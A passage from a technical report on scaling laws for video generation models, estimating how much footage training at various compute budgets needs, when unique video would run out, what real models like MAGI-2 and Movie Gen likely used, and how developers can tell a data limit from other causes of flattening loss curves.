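| 480p, 16 frames per second | 22.5 million | 32,760 | 10.3N | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 720p, 16 frames per second | 51.8 million | 75,600 | 17.0N | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 720p, 24 frames per second | 77.8 million | 111,600 | 22.6N | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |

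An H100 processor running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At that rate, one pass over an hour of 480p video would take a little over two hours, and the same pass in the table's sharpest format would take about 17 hours.

Raising the resolution from 480p to 720p at 16 frames per second multiplies the tokens by 2.3 but the compute by 3.8, because each token attends to more tokens. Longer clips also raise the compute per token, which reaches about 35N for 30-second clips at 480p, nearly six times the usual 6N. Developers can reduce the compute by restricting attention to nearby frames or by doing most of their training at low resolution.

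### What the video law implies

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the law of Yin and colleagues gives

N = 1.5787 × (10²⁴)^0.4146 ≈ 14.1 billion parameters

D = 10²⁴ / (6 × 14.1 × 10⁹) ≈ 11.8 trillion tokens

At 22.5 million tokens an hour, a training budget of 10²⁴ FLOP requires about 527,000 hours of 480p video. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the same calculation gives a model with 95 billion parameters trained on 175 trillion tokens, or 7.8 million hours. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore requires about 15 times as much footage. The larger amount is only 0.3 per cent of the running time of YouTube, but more than six times what NVIDIA kept after strict filtering for Cosmos-Predict2.5.

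Including attention over five-second clips raises the compute per token, which lowers the footage to about 306,000 hours at 10²⁴ FLOP and 5.9 million hours at 10²⁶ FLOP. The break-even figures below do not include attention.

Yin and colleagues located the best model size only at budgets of up to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so these results extrapolate their law by a factor of about 170,000 at 10²⁴ FLOP and about 17 million at 10²⁶. They tested small models at low resolutions and warn that larger models and higher resolutions may need a new fit. Extrapolating to 10²⁶ FLOP also gives an odd ratio of about 1,850 training tokens per parameter, whereas their own large test used 195.

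Other fits give quite different answers at 10²⁶ FLOP:

- The second tuned law of Yin and colleagues, which they derived from the loss formula, implies 5.8 million hours.
- Their law for poorly tuned models implies 1.5 million.
- The video fits of Ge and colleagues, with about 80 tokens per active parameter at 10²¹ FLOP and data growing as roughly C^0.45, imply about 0.9 million.

Lower resolution has the opposite effect, raising the number of hours needed because each hour holds fewer tokens. The scaling law came from 256-pixel video, which has only 3.7 million tokens per hour at 16 frames per second. Training entirely at that resolution would take 3.2 million hours of video at 10²⁴ FLOP and 48 million at 10²⁶. Developers usually move from low to high resolution during training, so the hours they need should fall between these figures and those for 480p.

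### Break-even budgets

The break-even budget is the switching budget from the first section, here worked out in hours. At 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the top of the fitted range, the law gives 10.4 billion tokens, or 462 hours at 480p. If the best exposure grows from there as C^b, then

C_switch = 6 × 10¹⁸ × (m·U / 462)^(1/b)

where U is now in hours and m is still the allowance for reuse. The next table uses the exponent of Yin and colleagues, which is 0.59 when rounded, for several stocks of general video.

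| Stock of general video | Hours | One pass | Each hour counts 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 clips | At most 1.2 million | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Linked videos after filtering | 5–21 million | 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁸ |
| LAION-BVD before filtering | 13.5 million | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| YouTube after filtering | 100–400 million | 8 × 10²⁷ to 8 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10²⁹ to 8 × 10³⁰ |
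| All of YouTube | 2.45 billion | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³² |

The second row covers the roughly 130 million hours of video at the links that Hochlehnert and colleagues found, after a filter that keeps 4 to 16 per cent. It is the most realistic row for a company that does not own a video platform. Access to all of YouTube would raise the limit about 150-fold, a bigger advantage than most differences in model design could provide.

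The exponent, the share of video that survives filtering, and the value of repetition are especially uncertain inputs to the formula, so the next table varies all three for the linked videos. Tong and colleagues found an exponent of 0.53 for text and 0.63 for still images. The values of m are close to the most that repetition could add under the fits for images (2), text (15) and driving video (100).

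| Share surviving | m | b = 0.53 | b = 0.59 | b = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (5.2 million hours) | 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 4% | 2 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 4% | 15 | 4 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| 4% | 100 | 2 × 10³⁰ | 1 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 16% (20.8 million hours) | 1 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 16% | 2 | 1 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 16% | 15 | 6 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁸ | 1 × 10²⁸ |
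| 16% | 100 | 2 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ |

The estimated budgets span about six orders of magnitude. At the middle exponent, increasing the number of useful passes from 2 to 15 raises the budget about 30-fold, and keeping 16 per cent of footage after filtering instead of 4 per cent raises it about tenfold. Increasing the exponent from 0.53 to 0.63 lowers the budget by a factor of 16 to 100, depending on the row.

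The rows for 15 and 100 passes are also optimistic, because they use the ceiling on repetition. If training stopped once another pass was only half as useful as fresh footage, those values of m would roughly halve, and the budget at which footage runs out would fall to about a third. A sparse model could lower that budget by another factor of up to three.

### Driving and robot footage

For driving footage, the compute law of Besnier and colleagues implies a training budget of about 1.75 × 10²¹ FLOP for their nine-billion-parameter model. Training it optimally already required about two passes over the distinct clips.

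The experiment with 55 hours of footage implies an R* of about 90, at which each clip would be worth about 46 new clips if repetition stopped at a sensible point. If demand for driving clips grows with training compute as C^0.22, as the driving fits imply, the dataset would run out at about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If demand grows as C^0.59, as in the law for general video, it would run out at about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Both estimates are only as reliable as the fits behind them. If large driving models benefit from repeated data only as much as language models do, the limits fall to roughly 2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²² FLOP, respectively.

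For robots, nobody has fitted either a data exponent or a repetition constant, so there is no comparable break-even budget to work out.

### What real models have used

Few developers publish the training compute of their video models, but some publish enough to estimate it. Sand AI's announcement *MAGI-2* (2026) reports that its November model has 480 billion parameters, about 28 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the active parameters and the tokens gives 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP. This omits attention, which could raise the total several times because the model generates clips of up to 30 seconds. A preview version from August had about 6 billion active parameters and used a third of the data, which comes to about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Sand AI's estimated training compute therefore rose about 14-fold in three months.

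At the low end, *Summer-22B* (2026) describes a video diffusion model trained on about 50 million clips and 500 billion tokens, using $150,000 of compute. If "22B" means 22 billion parameters, training took about 7 × 10²² FLOP.

Only outside estimates exist for the largest models. The research group Epoch AI puts Movie Gen's training compute slightly below 10²⁵ FLOP. It judges that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 exceeded 10²⁵, because they produced better video than Movie Gen and their developers had more chips. It doubts that other leading generators passed that level, but could not rule out the Chinese models Kling and Seedance. The estimates date from around mid-2025, and Epoch AI labels those for Sora and Veo speculative.

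| Model | Footage | Basis of the estimate | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model of Besnier and colleagues, 9 billion parameters | Driving | Worked back from its compute law | 2 × 10²¹ |
| MAGI-2 Preview | General | Active parameters and tokens | 5 × 10²² |
| *Summer-22B* | General | Parameters and tokens | 7 × 10²² |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Robot | Reported | 9.5 × 10²² |
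| MAGI-2 | General | Active parameters and tokens | 7 × 10²³ |
| Movie Gen | General | Epoch AI | Just under 10²⁵ |
| Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 | General | Quality and available chips | Probably above 10²⁵ |

Yin and colleagues appear to put Movie Gen's training compute far lower than Epoch AI does, at about 10²² FLOP. They say their scaling law reduces model size by 39.9 per cent at Movie Gen's compute, and they give the same percentage for a budget of 10²² FLOP. But they also note that Meta used 6,144 H100 processors, which at 40 per cent of peak speed would perform 10²² operations in a little over an hour. Epoch AI's figure is much more plausible, as it would take about 47 days on the same processors.

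Estimating a video model's training compute from its quality is risky. MAGI-2 took first place for turning images into video in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's rankings, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026). Yet even if attention tripled its compute to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have used only about a fifth as much as Movie Gen. Better data, sparsity or post-training can evidently make up for a smaller budget, so Sora and Veo might have used less compute than their quality suggests.

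MAGI-2 also provides a rough check on the scaling laws. It was trained on 4 trillion tokens, about 143 per active parameter. For the same compute, the law of Yin and colleagues, which the break-even tables use, gives nearly 800 tokens per parameter, and the fits of Ge and colleagues, extrapolated to this scale, give about 40. Sand AI may not have aimed for the compute-optimal split, but its choice suggests that the law used in the tables overstates how much footage is needed. If all 4 trillion tokens were video, they would amount to about 178,000 hours at 480p or 1.1 million hours at 256 by 256 pixels. Some of the tokens were text and audio, so the actual footage was less than this at either resolution.

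### When budgets might reach the limit

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly through higher spending. If a leading video model used 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025 and budgets grew at that rate, they would have passed the limit for strictly filtered links, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in the second half of 2026. They would reach the limit for a looser filter, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in early 2028. If each strictly filtered hour could count 15 times, budgets would not reach the strict filter's limit until late 2029.

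That growth rate covers AI models of every kind. Training compute for video models may grow more slowly, because companies also need chips for language models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's language model Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Under the law of Yin and colleagues, a video model trained with that much compute would use about 19 million hours of 480p footage, which is nearly all that would remain after a 16 per cent filter on the linked videos. Some companies have thus had enough compute to reach the limit for a single pass since at least 2025, but have used it for other models.

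OpenAI withdrew Sora in spring 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, says it used too much compute. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the decision as part of a broader cut to server-intensive "side projects" and adds that xAI and Google continued working on video. Neither account separates training compute from the compute used to serve users, but the episode shows that a video project can lose access to chips long before it runs out of footage.

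Serving costs lower the break-even budget because they encourage developers to train smaller models on more data. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the scaling law of Yin and colleagues gives a model with 37 billion parameters, trained on about 2 million hours of 480p video. A model a quarter of that size, trained with the same compute, would need about 8 million hours. In general, halving the model size lowers the break-even budget to less than a third of its previous value.

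Sparse models are another way to hold down running costs. MAGI-2 uses under 6 per cent of its parameters for each token, and 智东西 gives its price as 0.5 yuan per second of 1080p video, about a tenth of the price of Seedance 2.5. Prices also reflect competition and subsidies, but sparsity must help to keep this one low. A developer who cuts running costs this way has less reason to train a smaller model for longer, which reduces the demand for footage.

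### What developers expect to run short of

Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that it is "hard to imagine ever fully running out of video data". He acknowledges that video has less intelligence per bit than text, but argues that there is so much more of it that developers can keep adding data and seeing gains for a very long time. Tong and colleagues likewise describe unlabelled video as largely untapped, and found that adding it to training did not harm a model's language ability.

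The break-even tables support Peebles for a company with access to all of YouTube, where even one pass over the filtered video would be enough for training runs of up to about 10²⁸ FLOP. They support him less for a company that has to download or license its footage. His point about intelligence per bit also suggests that compute will be the tighter limit. If a model learns less from a token of video than from a token of text, a developer has to pay to process more tokens for the same improvement, and may run out of money before it runs out of footage.

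Epoch AI took a more moderate view in a 2024 forecast. It expected images, video and audio to roughly triple the data available for training, and estimated the total by 2030 at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. These budgets aren't comparable with the ones above, because Epoch AI converted footage into an equivalent amount of text and considered general-purpose models, not video generators.

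Developers of driving and robot models have more reason to worry about data, because they cannot simply download the footage they need. This doesn't contradict Peebles, since footage that shows the effects of a robot's commands can be severely scarce even with billions of hours of video on the web.

Others emphasise compute. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a world model trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes, and says that its performance improves with training compute and should keep improving. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) attributes the first Sora's grasp of object permanence, that things still exist when out of sight, to larger pretraining budgets. But a larger budget normally means training a larger model on more footage. Neither company reports raising compute while holding the footage fixed, so their results can't show whether the extra compute or the extra footage mattered.

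A controlled experiment isolates compute, though in a very narrow setting. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to generate video of a small Rubik's Cube going through nine prescribed turns. A simulator supplied as much new video as they wanted, and no model saw the same clip twice. For a model with 120 million parameters, increasing the number of training videos from 5 million to 8 million raised the share of completely correct frames only from 48.1 to 49.3 per cent. A model with a billion parameters reached 83.7 per cent, using about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

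This experiment had an unlimited supply of new footage, so compute was the limit, and making errors rare would take far more compute. Guo and colleagues fitted two curves to their results to estimate how much would be needed for 98 per cent accuracy, but the estimates differed so widely that the researchers do not treat either as reliable. They also found a way to improve accuracy that takes less compute, which is to teach the model to track the colours of the stickers as well as generate the video. This raised a 20-million-parameter model's accuracy from 31.1 to 67.3 per cent with the same number of videos.

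Even freely available web video costs money to store and move. Ethan He, a former xAI researcher who helped build the video generator Grok Imagine, says this costs several million dollars a month, excluding processors, according to 极客公园 (2026), in *视频模型巨大的“隐形成本”，没人告诉你*. A billion videos of 5 megabytes each fill 5 petabytes, and the compressed versions used in training take up about as much again. Storing both on Amazon's cloud would cost over $200,000 a month. Moving them costs more, because the collection must be transferred from storage to the processors again for every experiment with a new mix of data. Companies with their own data centres avoid much of this expense, but a smaller developer may be unable to afford more footage even while plenty remains on the web.

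## How to find the point where returns flatten

A break-even budget gives a rough idea of when footage will run out. To find out whether a particular model has reached that point, developers have to study its training runs. They usually look for a curve that levels off, but losses and benchmark scores can also level off for reasons unrelated to footage.

### Slowing, bends and ceilings

Every power law slows down. The compute law that Besnier and colleagues fitted to driving video is

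L = 0.0522 + 0.5955·C^(−0.154)

with C in units of 10¹² FLOP. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the second term by about 0.70. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 30 per cent of the gap between the loss and its floor of 0.0522, wherever on the curve a developer starts. The table begins near the budget of the nine-billion-parameter driving model.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Gap above the floor | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
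|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.0754 | 0.0232 | – |
| 1.4 × 10²² | 0.0685 | 0.0163 | 0.0069 |
| 1.4 × 10²³ | 0.0636 | 0.0114 | 0.0049 |
| 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.0602 | 0.0080 | 0.0034 |

These losses follow the same law throughout, and halving the gap takes about 90 times as much compute at any point. Slowing is normal under this law, even though it looks like the end of progress on an ordinary graph.

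A bend is a real departure from the scaling law. Each tenfold increase removes a smaller share of the gap than the one before, so large runs have higher losses than those extrapolated from small runs. A shortage of unique footage can cause a bend. A ceiling is a limit of the test. The model may still be improving, but the test can no longer measure the improvement.

To tell ordinary slowing from a bend, a developer can subtract the floor from each loss and plot the results on logarithmic axes, where ordinary slowing gives a straight line. This only works if the floor is right. With an assumed floor of 0.045, successive increases in compute in the table would appear to remove 23, 21 and then 18 per cent of the remaining gap between the loss and the floor, which looks like a bend. With a floor of 0.060, those percentages would rise from 45 to 94.

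A bend in the loss curve can also be smaller than the error in predicting a large run's loss. If a shortage of footage meant that the next tenfold scale-up closed 20 per cent of the gap instead of 30, the loss would be 0.0023 higher. The nine-billion-parameter model missed its predicted loss by 0.0028, probably because of its learning rate.

### Why a denoising loss cannot reach zero

Even a perfect video diffusion model can only predict the average of the many clips that could have produced a noisy input. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, derived the error that remains. With x₁ for the clean clip and x_t for the mixture, as in the first section, the lowest possible squared error in predicting the clip is

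J*(t) = E‖x₁‖² − E‖E[x₁ | x_t]‖²

This is the average variance that remains in the clean clip once the mixture is known. With very little noise, the mixture almost identifies the clip, and J* is close to zero. When the input is pure noise, the best guess is the average of all clips, and J* equals the variance of the whole dataset. For a network that predicts velocity, the limit is J*(t)/(1 − t)². The floor of the training loss is the average of these limits over the noise levels sampled during training, so it depends on the data and the noise settings but not on the network.

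Xu and colleagues estimated this floor for several image datasets. They then trained models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the best losses followed a power law in compute more closely after they subtracted the floor. They warn against trying to reach it, because a model that fits its training set perfectly may be overfitting.

Loss floors from different studies cannot be compared, because the floor depends on the scale of the autoencoder's output. Suppose every number in a compressed clip were an independent Gaussian with standard deviation s, and training added noise of standard deviation 1 and drew t uniformly between 0 and 1. The floor, or lowest possible flow-matching loss, would be πs/2 per number. An autoencoder that halved the scale of its output would halve the floor, although the video would be no easier to predict.

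The same caution applies to Yin and colleagues' floor of 0.4856 and the driving floor of 0.0522, because they come from different footage, clip formats, objectives and noise settings.

Even within the driving study, the fitted floors mean different things. The compute law's 0.0522 is the loss with unlimited compute. The size law's 0.0595 is the loss of an unlimited model trained on 10 million clips, and 0.0748 is the loss of the nine-billion-parameter model after unlimited training. Besnier and colleagues advise caution about the 0.0522 figure because their dataset is finite.

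### Fitting the curve

The first step is to tune the learning rate and batch size at every model size, because poorly tuned large models can create a false bend in the scaling curve or, as Yin and colleagues found, distort the fitted exponents.

The next step is to find the best model size at several compute budgets. Developers usually fit a parabola to each IsoFLOP curve and take its lowest point. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method gives wrong answers even on noise-free artificial data. An IsoFLOP curve is steeper on one side than the other unless the exponents α and β are equal, and this asymmetry shifts the parabola's minimum away from the true one. When one exponent was three times the other, the method recovered the rate at which the optimum grows with compute, but underestimated the best number of training tokens by about 23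 per cent. The error grows with the range of model sizes tested. If those sizes also drift away from the optimum as budgets rise, the error changes with compute, which makes the estimated growth rate wrong too.

These errors can affect forecasts of when data will run out. Czech and colleagues applied the parabola method to published runs for Meta's language model Llama 3 and extrapolated to its full training budget. This gave about 60 per cent more tokens than a direct fit of the loss formula. The two methods nearly agreed after they removed budgets whose curves were off-centre or too shallow. They recommend the direct fit. For any given α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so a program only has to search over the two exponents.

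A direct fit still depends on the formula. The Chinchilla law adds separate penalties for model size and data, which implies that the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on how much data it trains on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large grids of language model runs, one called Farseer and the other their own SK-Grid. Increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the two separate effects combined. The Chinchilla formula fitted well in the middle of each grid but was off by several per cent at the corners, where large models had little data or small models had a great deal. Their alternative adds one exponent, k:

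L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45.

| Runs | Formula | Error within the fitted range | Error far beyond it | Fitted floor E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Chinchilla | 0.77% | 2.46% | 0.45 |
| Farseer | Skaling | 0.41% | 2.31% | 0.03 |
| SK-Grid | Chinchilla | 0.81% | 5.17% | 1.75 |
| SK-Grid | Skaling | 0.33% | 0.70% | 1.14 |

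The SK-Grid results show why developers should hold out their largest runs when they fit a law, then check how well it predicts them. The Chinchilla formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation within the fitted range, but its error was more than six times as large far outside that range. However, the new formula did only about as well as the Chinchilla formula on the original Chinchilla runs and on a set of models trained on code, where k was between 0.77 and 0.90.

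The choice of formula also changes the estimate of how much data is needed. On the Farseer runs, a thousandfold increase in compute requires about 35 times as much data under the Chinchilla fit but only about 22 times as much under the Skaling fit. On SK-Grid, however, the Skaling fit gives a slightly higher estimate than the Chinchilla fit.

The floor is the least certain result. Refitting the Chinchilla formula to different subsets of SK-Grid changed the estimated floor by only about 0.02, but switching to another formula changed it by 0.61. An exponent k below 1 and a high floor both make the loss fall more slowly at large scale, and none of the runs was large enough to separate the two effects. Videau and colleagues therefore do not interpret the Farseer estimate of 0.03 as evidence that the loss could fall almost to zero.

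A confidence interval from a single formula can therefore be far too narrow. Developers should report the floor from every formula that predicts the held-out runs well, along with how much each floor varies when the formula is refitted. For example, RoboJEPA's fitted floors on real robot recordings ranged from 0.098 to 0.218. A claim that a model is near saturation is convincing only if every formula that predicts well gives a floor close to the current loss.

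### Finding the input that binds

A bend does not reveal its own cause. To find it, a developer can change one input at a time.

| Change | Kept fixed | What a large fall in loss suggests |
|---|---|---|
| More unique footage | Exposure and model size | The model is data-bound |
| More passes over the same footage | Unique footage and model size | The model is compute-bound and needs longer training |
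| Larger model | Unique footage and exposure | The model is compute-bound and too small |

Usually all three changes help a little, so the developer has to compare the gains. According to the fitted driving laws, doubling the size of the 135-million-parameter model would lower its loss by about 0.005, and doubling its exposure would lower it by about 0.002. Using a hundred times as much unique footage lowered the loss by 0.004, or about 0.0006 per doubling. That model was therefore compute-bound, but a larger one would need its own test because it would make more passes over the same footage.

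Qin and colleagues published a law in July 2026 that combines the three inputs, though they fitted it only to text. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. With U for unique tokens and X for the extra tokens that come from repetition, the law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U + η·X)^β

η is the value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one. It follows the repetition formula from the section on reuse, with r = X/U:

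η = (R*/r)·(1 − exp(−r/R*))

The difference is that R*, the most that repetition can add, is no longer a constant:

R* = K·(U/N)^(−0.42)·N^(−0.41), with K ≈ 56,000

R* falls from about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters to about 4 for one with 600 million, when both have 20 unique tokens per parameter. A version with a constant R* predicted held-out runs about 40 per cent less accurately.

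The law divides training into three regimes. For a 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion unique tokens, the published constants give a loss of about 2.71 after one pass, 2.36 with unlimited repetition, and 2.02 with unlimited fresh text.

- Between 2.71 and 2.36, the run is compute-bound, because more passes still help.
- Between 2.36 and 2.02, it is data-bound. Repetition has nothing left to offer, and only new text lowers the loss.
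- At 2.02, it is model-bound, and only a larger network would help.

Combining the powers in the formula for R* shows that it is proportional to U^(−0.42)·N^(0.01). For a fixed dataset, the size of the model therefore hardly matters, while a larger dataset tolerates less repetition. But Khandelwal and colleagues found that repeating the same images hurt larger models more, and the theory in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* predicts that larger datasets tolerate more repetition. The fit is too uncertain to settle either disagreement. The 95 per cent interval for the exponent of U runs from −0.71 to −0.15.

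The law's predictions for larger models are also imprecise. When Qin and colleagues fitted it only to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, its typical error on the larger ones was about 8 per cent of the loss. At a loss of 2.4, that is about 0.19, more than half the improvement from unlimited repetition in the example above. Even with over 250,000 processor-hours of experiments, the interval for the loss floor runs from 1.0 to 1.6. A video developer could organise an experiment around the same three limits, but would need to refit the constants.

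### A joint fit on video

In *RayDer*, Prestel, Baumann and colleagues (2026) varied both compute and the amount of unique video. Their model learns from ordinary video to show a static scene from a new camera position, without being given the original camera's position. They trained it at four sizes, from 59 million to 743 million parameters, on 1, 10 and 100 per cent of 2.7 million videos.

With 1 per cent of the videos, models of every size reached about the same quality, and large models sometimes did worse than small ones because they overfitted. With more videos, larger models became useful again. A data limit should produce this pattern, in which adding compute stops helping until more footage is added.

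For the best models at each level of compute, they fitted

error = E + (a·C^(−α) + b·U^(−β))^γ

where U is the number of distinct videos. This has the same outer exponent as the Skaling law, but with total compute and unique data as its inputs. For squared pixel error, α is 0.40, β is 0.60 and γ is 2.82. The formula explains 99.7 per cent of the variation. The published constants a and b give errors far too small to match the measured ones in the stated units, so the exponents are more useful than the constants.

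Prestel and colleagues measured that fit on the runs they used to make it, so it may be much less accurate for larger models, as the Chinchilla formula was on SK-Grid. They refitted the formula on harder test sets and got similarly close fits, which shows that its form suits other scenes but not that it extrapolates. Showing a static scene from a new angle is also easier than predicting what will happen next, so a video generator could reach its data limit at a very different point.

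Another comparison tested training on general video against training on about 250,000 videos of static scenes, which were more similar to the test. On a standard measure of image accuracy (higher is better), the largest model scored 28.68 decibels with the static videos, 29.38 with the general collection, and 29.42 with both. The general collection's larger size more than made up for its being less similar to the test.

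### Whether a lower loss means a better world model

Loss measures how well a model predicts clips like the ones it trained on, but a world model for planning also has to predict what happens in situations it has not seen. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested this with simulated video of balls that rolled, collided or fell. They trained diffusion models with 22 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million clips, then measured how far the balls' speeds in generated clips were from the correct ones.

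Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, more data and larger models steadily reduced the error. For a ball moving at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 to 0.012. The measuring software had an error of 0.010 even on real simulator clips, so the test could show little further improvement. Outside the training range, the largest model's error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it. A medium-sized model's error went from 0.433 to 0.328 and then to 0.358 as its training set grew.

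The models seemed to copy the most similar training example. After training on clips of fast balls moving in both directions, one model sometimes made a slow ball reverse for no reason. After training on only red balls and blue squares, a model turned a red square into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests of colour against shape.

New combinations of familiar objects gave a better result. Kang and colleagues used eight types of object, showed four at a time, and kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged 67 per cent of the generated clips physically abnormal when the model had trained on six combinations, 18 per cent with 30, and 10 per cent with 60. A smaller model trained on 60 combinations produced 24 per cent abnormal clips, so model size also mattered. The researchers conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the amount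 of footage. Their experiment can't separate the effects of variety and amount, because each added combination came with 100,000 more videos.

In the same experiment, the share of abnormal clips fell from 67 to 10 per cent, but FVD, a common quality score, improved only from 22.1 to 18.7. A developer who looked only at FVD might have concluded that more data was hardly helping.

Kang and colleagues used small models and very simple scenes, so the failures they found may not apply to large video generators. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) partly addresses this. In its experiments, a moving support shakes an object and software measures the object's position in millimetres. A video model learned one of the more complex laws of this motion without any physics in its loss, and its output followed that law in unseen cases. But it could not produce the swing from a single starting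 frame, possibly because one frame doesn't show how fast something is moving. According to the study, most shaking produces small, simple swings, which can dominate an average score and hide violations of the harder laws.

Larger commercial models still do badly on some tests of physics. *The Flip Test* (2026) gives a model two starting frames that should lead to opposite outcomes and counts the pair as correct only if both videos are right. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. No model scored above 5.3 per cent on simulated scenes, and the best model on real scenes, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, scored 31.3 per cent.

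A model that always shows the same outcome for both frames gets half the videos right but none of the pairs, so a score below chance does not mean that most of the videos were wrong. The low scores suggest that models fail to account for the small detail that decides what happens. Within NVIDIA's Cosmos family, the overall score rose only from 10.3 per cent for Cosmos-Predict2.5 to 13.7 per cent for the much newer Cosmos3-Super. These models differ in design as well as size, so this is only weak evidence about scaling.

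### Longer predictions

In weather models, the returns to compute can depend on how far ahead the model has to predict. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang, 2026) studies models trained to predict the weather six hours ahead. These models forecast up to 240 hours ahead by using each prediction as the next input.

The error in six-hour forecasts fell with training compute along an almost perfect power law. For longer forecasts, the exponent was closer to zero, so the same increase in compute reduced the error by a smaller proportion. A developer who looked only at the six-hour error would overestimate how much a ten-day forecast would improve with more compute.

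This doesn't prove that compute stops helping with long forecasts, because Kiefer and colleagues fitted power laws without a floor, and some of the error in a long weather forecast is probably unavoidable. Plotting the driving law's total loss without subtracting its floor would make the apparent exponent shrink from about 0.047 to 0.021 over the range in the first table, even though the true exponent stays at 0.154. Unavoidable error that grows with the length of the forecast could lower the apparent exponent for longer weather forecasts in the same way.

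Average error also hid large differences among the 71 quantities the models predicted. Beyond about 180 hours, the relationship between training data and error no longer held for north–south winds at low altitude, though it still held for many other quantities. A video model's average loss could similarly keep falling because its predictions of roads and skies improve, even if its predictions of pedestrians do not. Developers should therefore measure error separately at several prediction lengths and for the kinds of event that matter most.

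### Faults that look like a data limit

A poor learning rate can make a large model perform worse than predicted from smaller ones, just as a shortage of data would. The simplest check is to retrain the large model with other settings. If that is too expensive, training a few models of intermediate size can show where the losses start to depart from the predicted curve. Besnier and colleagues had no models between 1.1 and 9 billion parameters and suggest adding some with 3 to 4 billion.

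A frozen autoencoder can also limit quality, because the generator can't restore detail that the autoencoder discards. Developers can measure this limit by compressing real clips, restoring them and scoring the results. If generated clips score almost as well as the restored ones, more footage won't help much. An autoencoder can also make the generator's task harder without losing any detail. To detect this, developers have to train the same model on the same footage with a different autoencoder. In image generators, the levelling-off at about 128 experts disappeared when researchers used features with more information about what the pictures showed.

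Training only on short predictions can create a similar false limit. A model may predict the next moment well but never learn to correct its own mistakes, which then build up over a longer sequence. Retraining the final stage on longer sequences from the same footage tests for this. The recipe change that lowered RoboJEPA's error floor included a change of this kind.

The weighting of noise levels can matter too. Xu and colleagues found that lower loss at some noise levels went with worse images, and that training with more weight on other levels improved an image generator's FID from 2.29 to 2.08. Average loss can therefore level off while quality still has room to improve, and improving it may not require more data.

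A saturated benchmark is the easiest fault to detect. A developer can run the benchmark on held-out real footage and compare the scores with those of the model's generated clips. If the real footage scores no better, the benchmark has reached its ceiling, and the developer needs a harder one before deciding whether to buy more footage or more compute.
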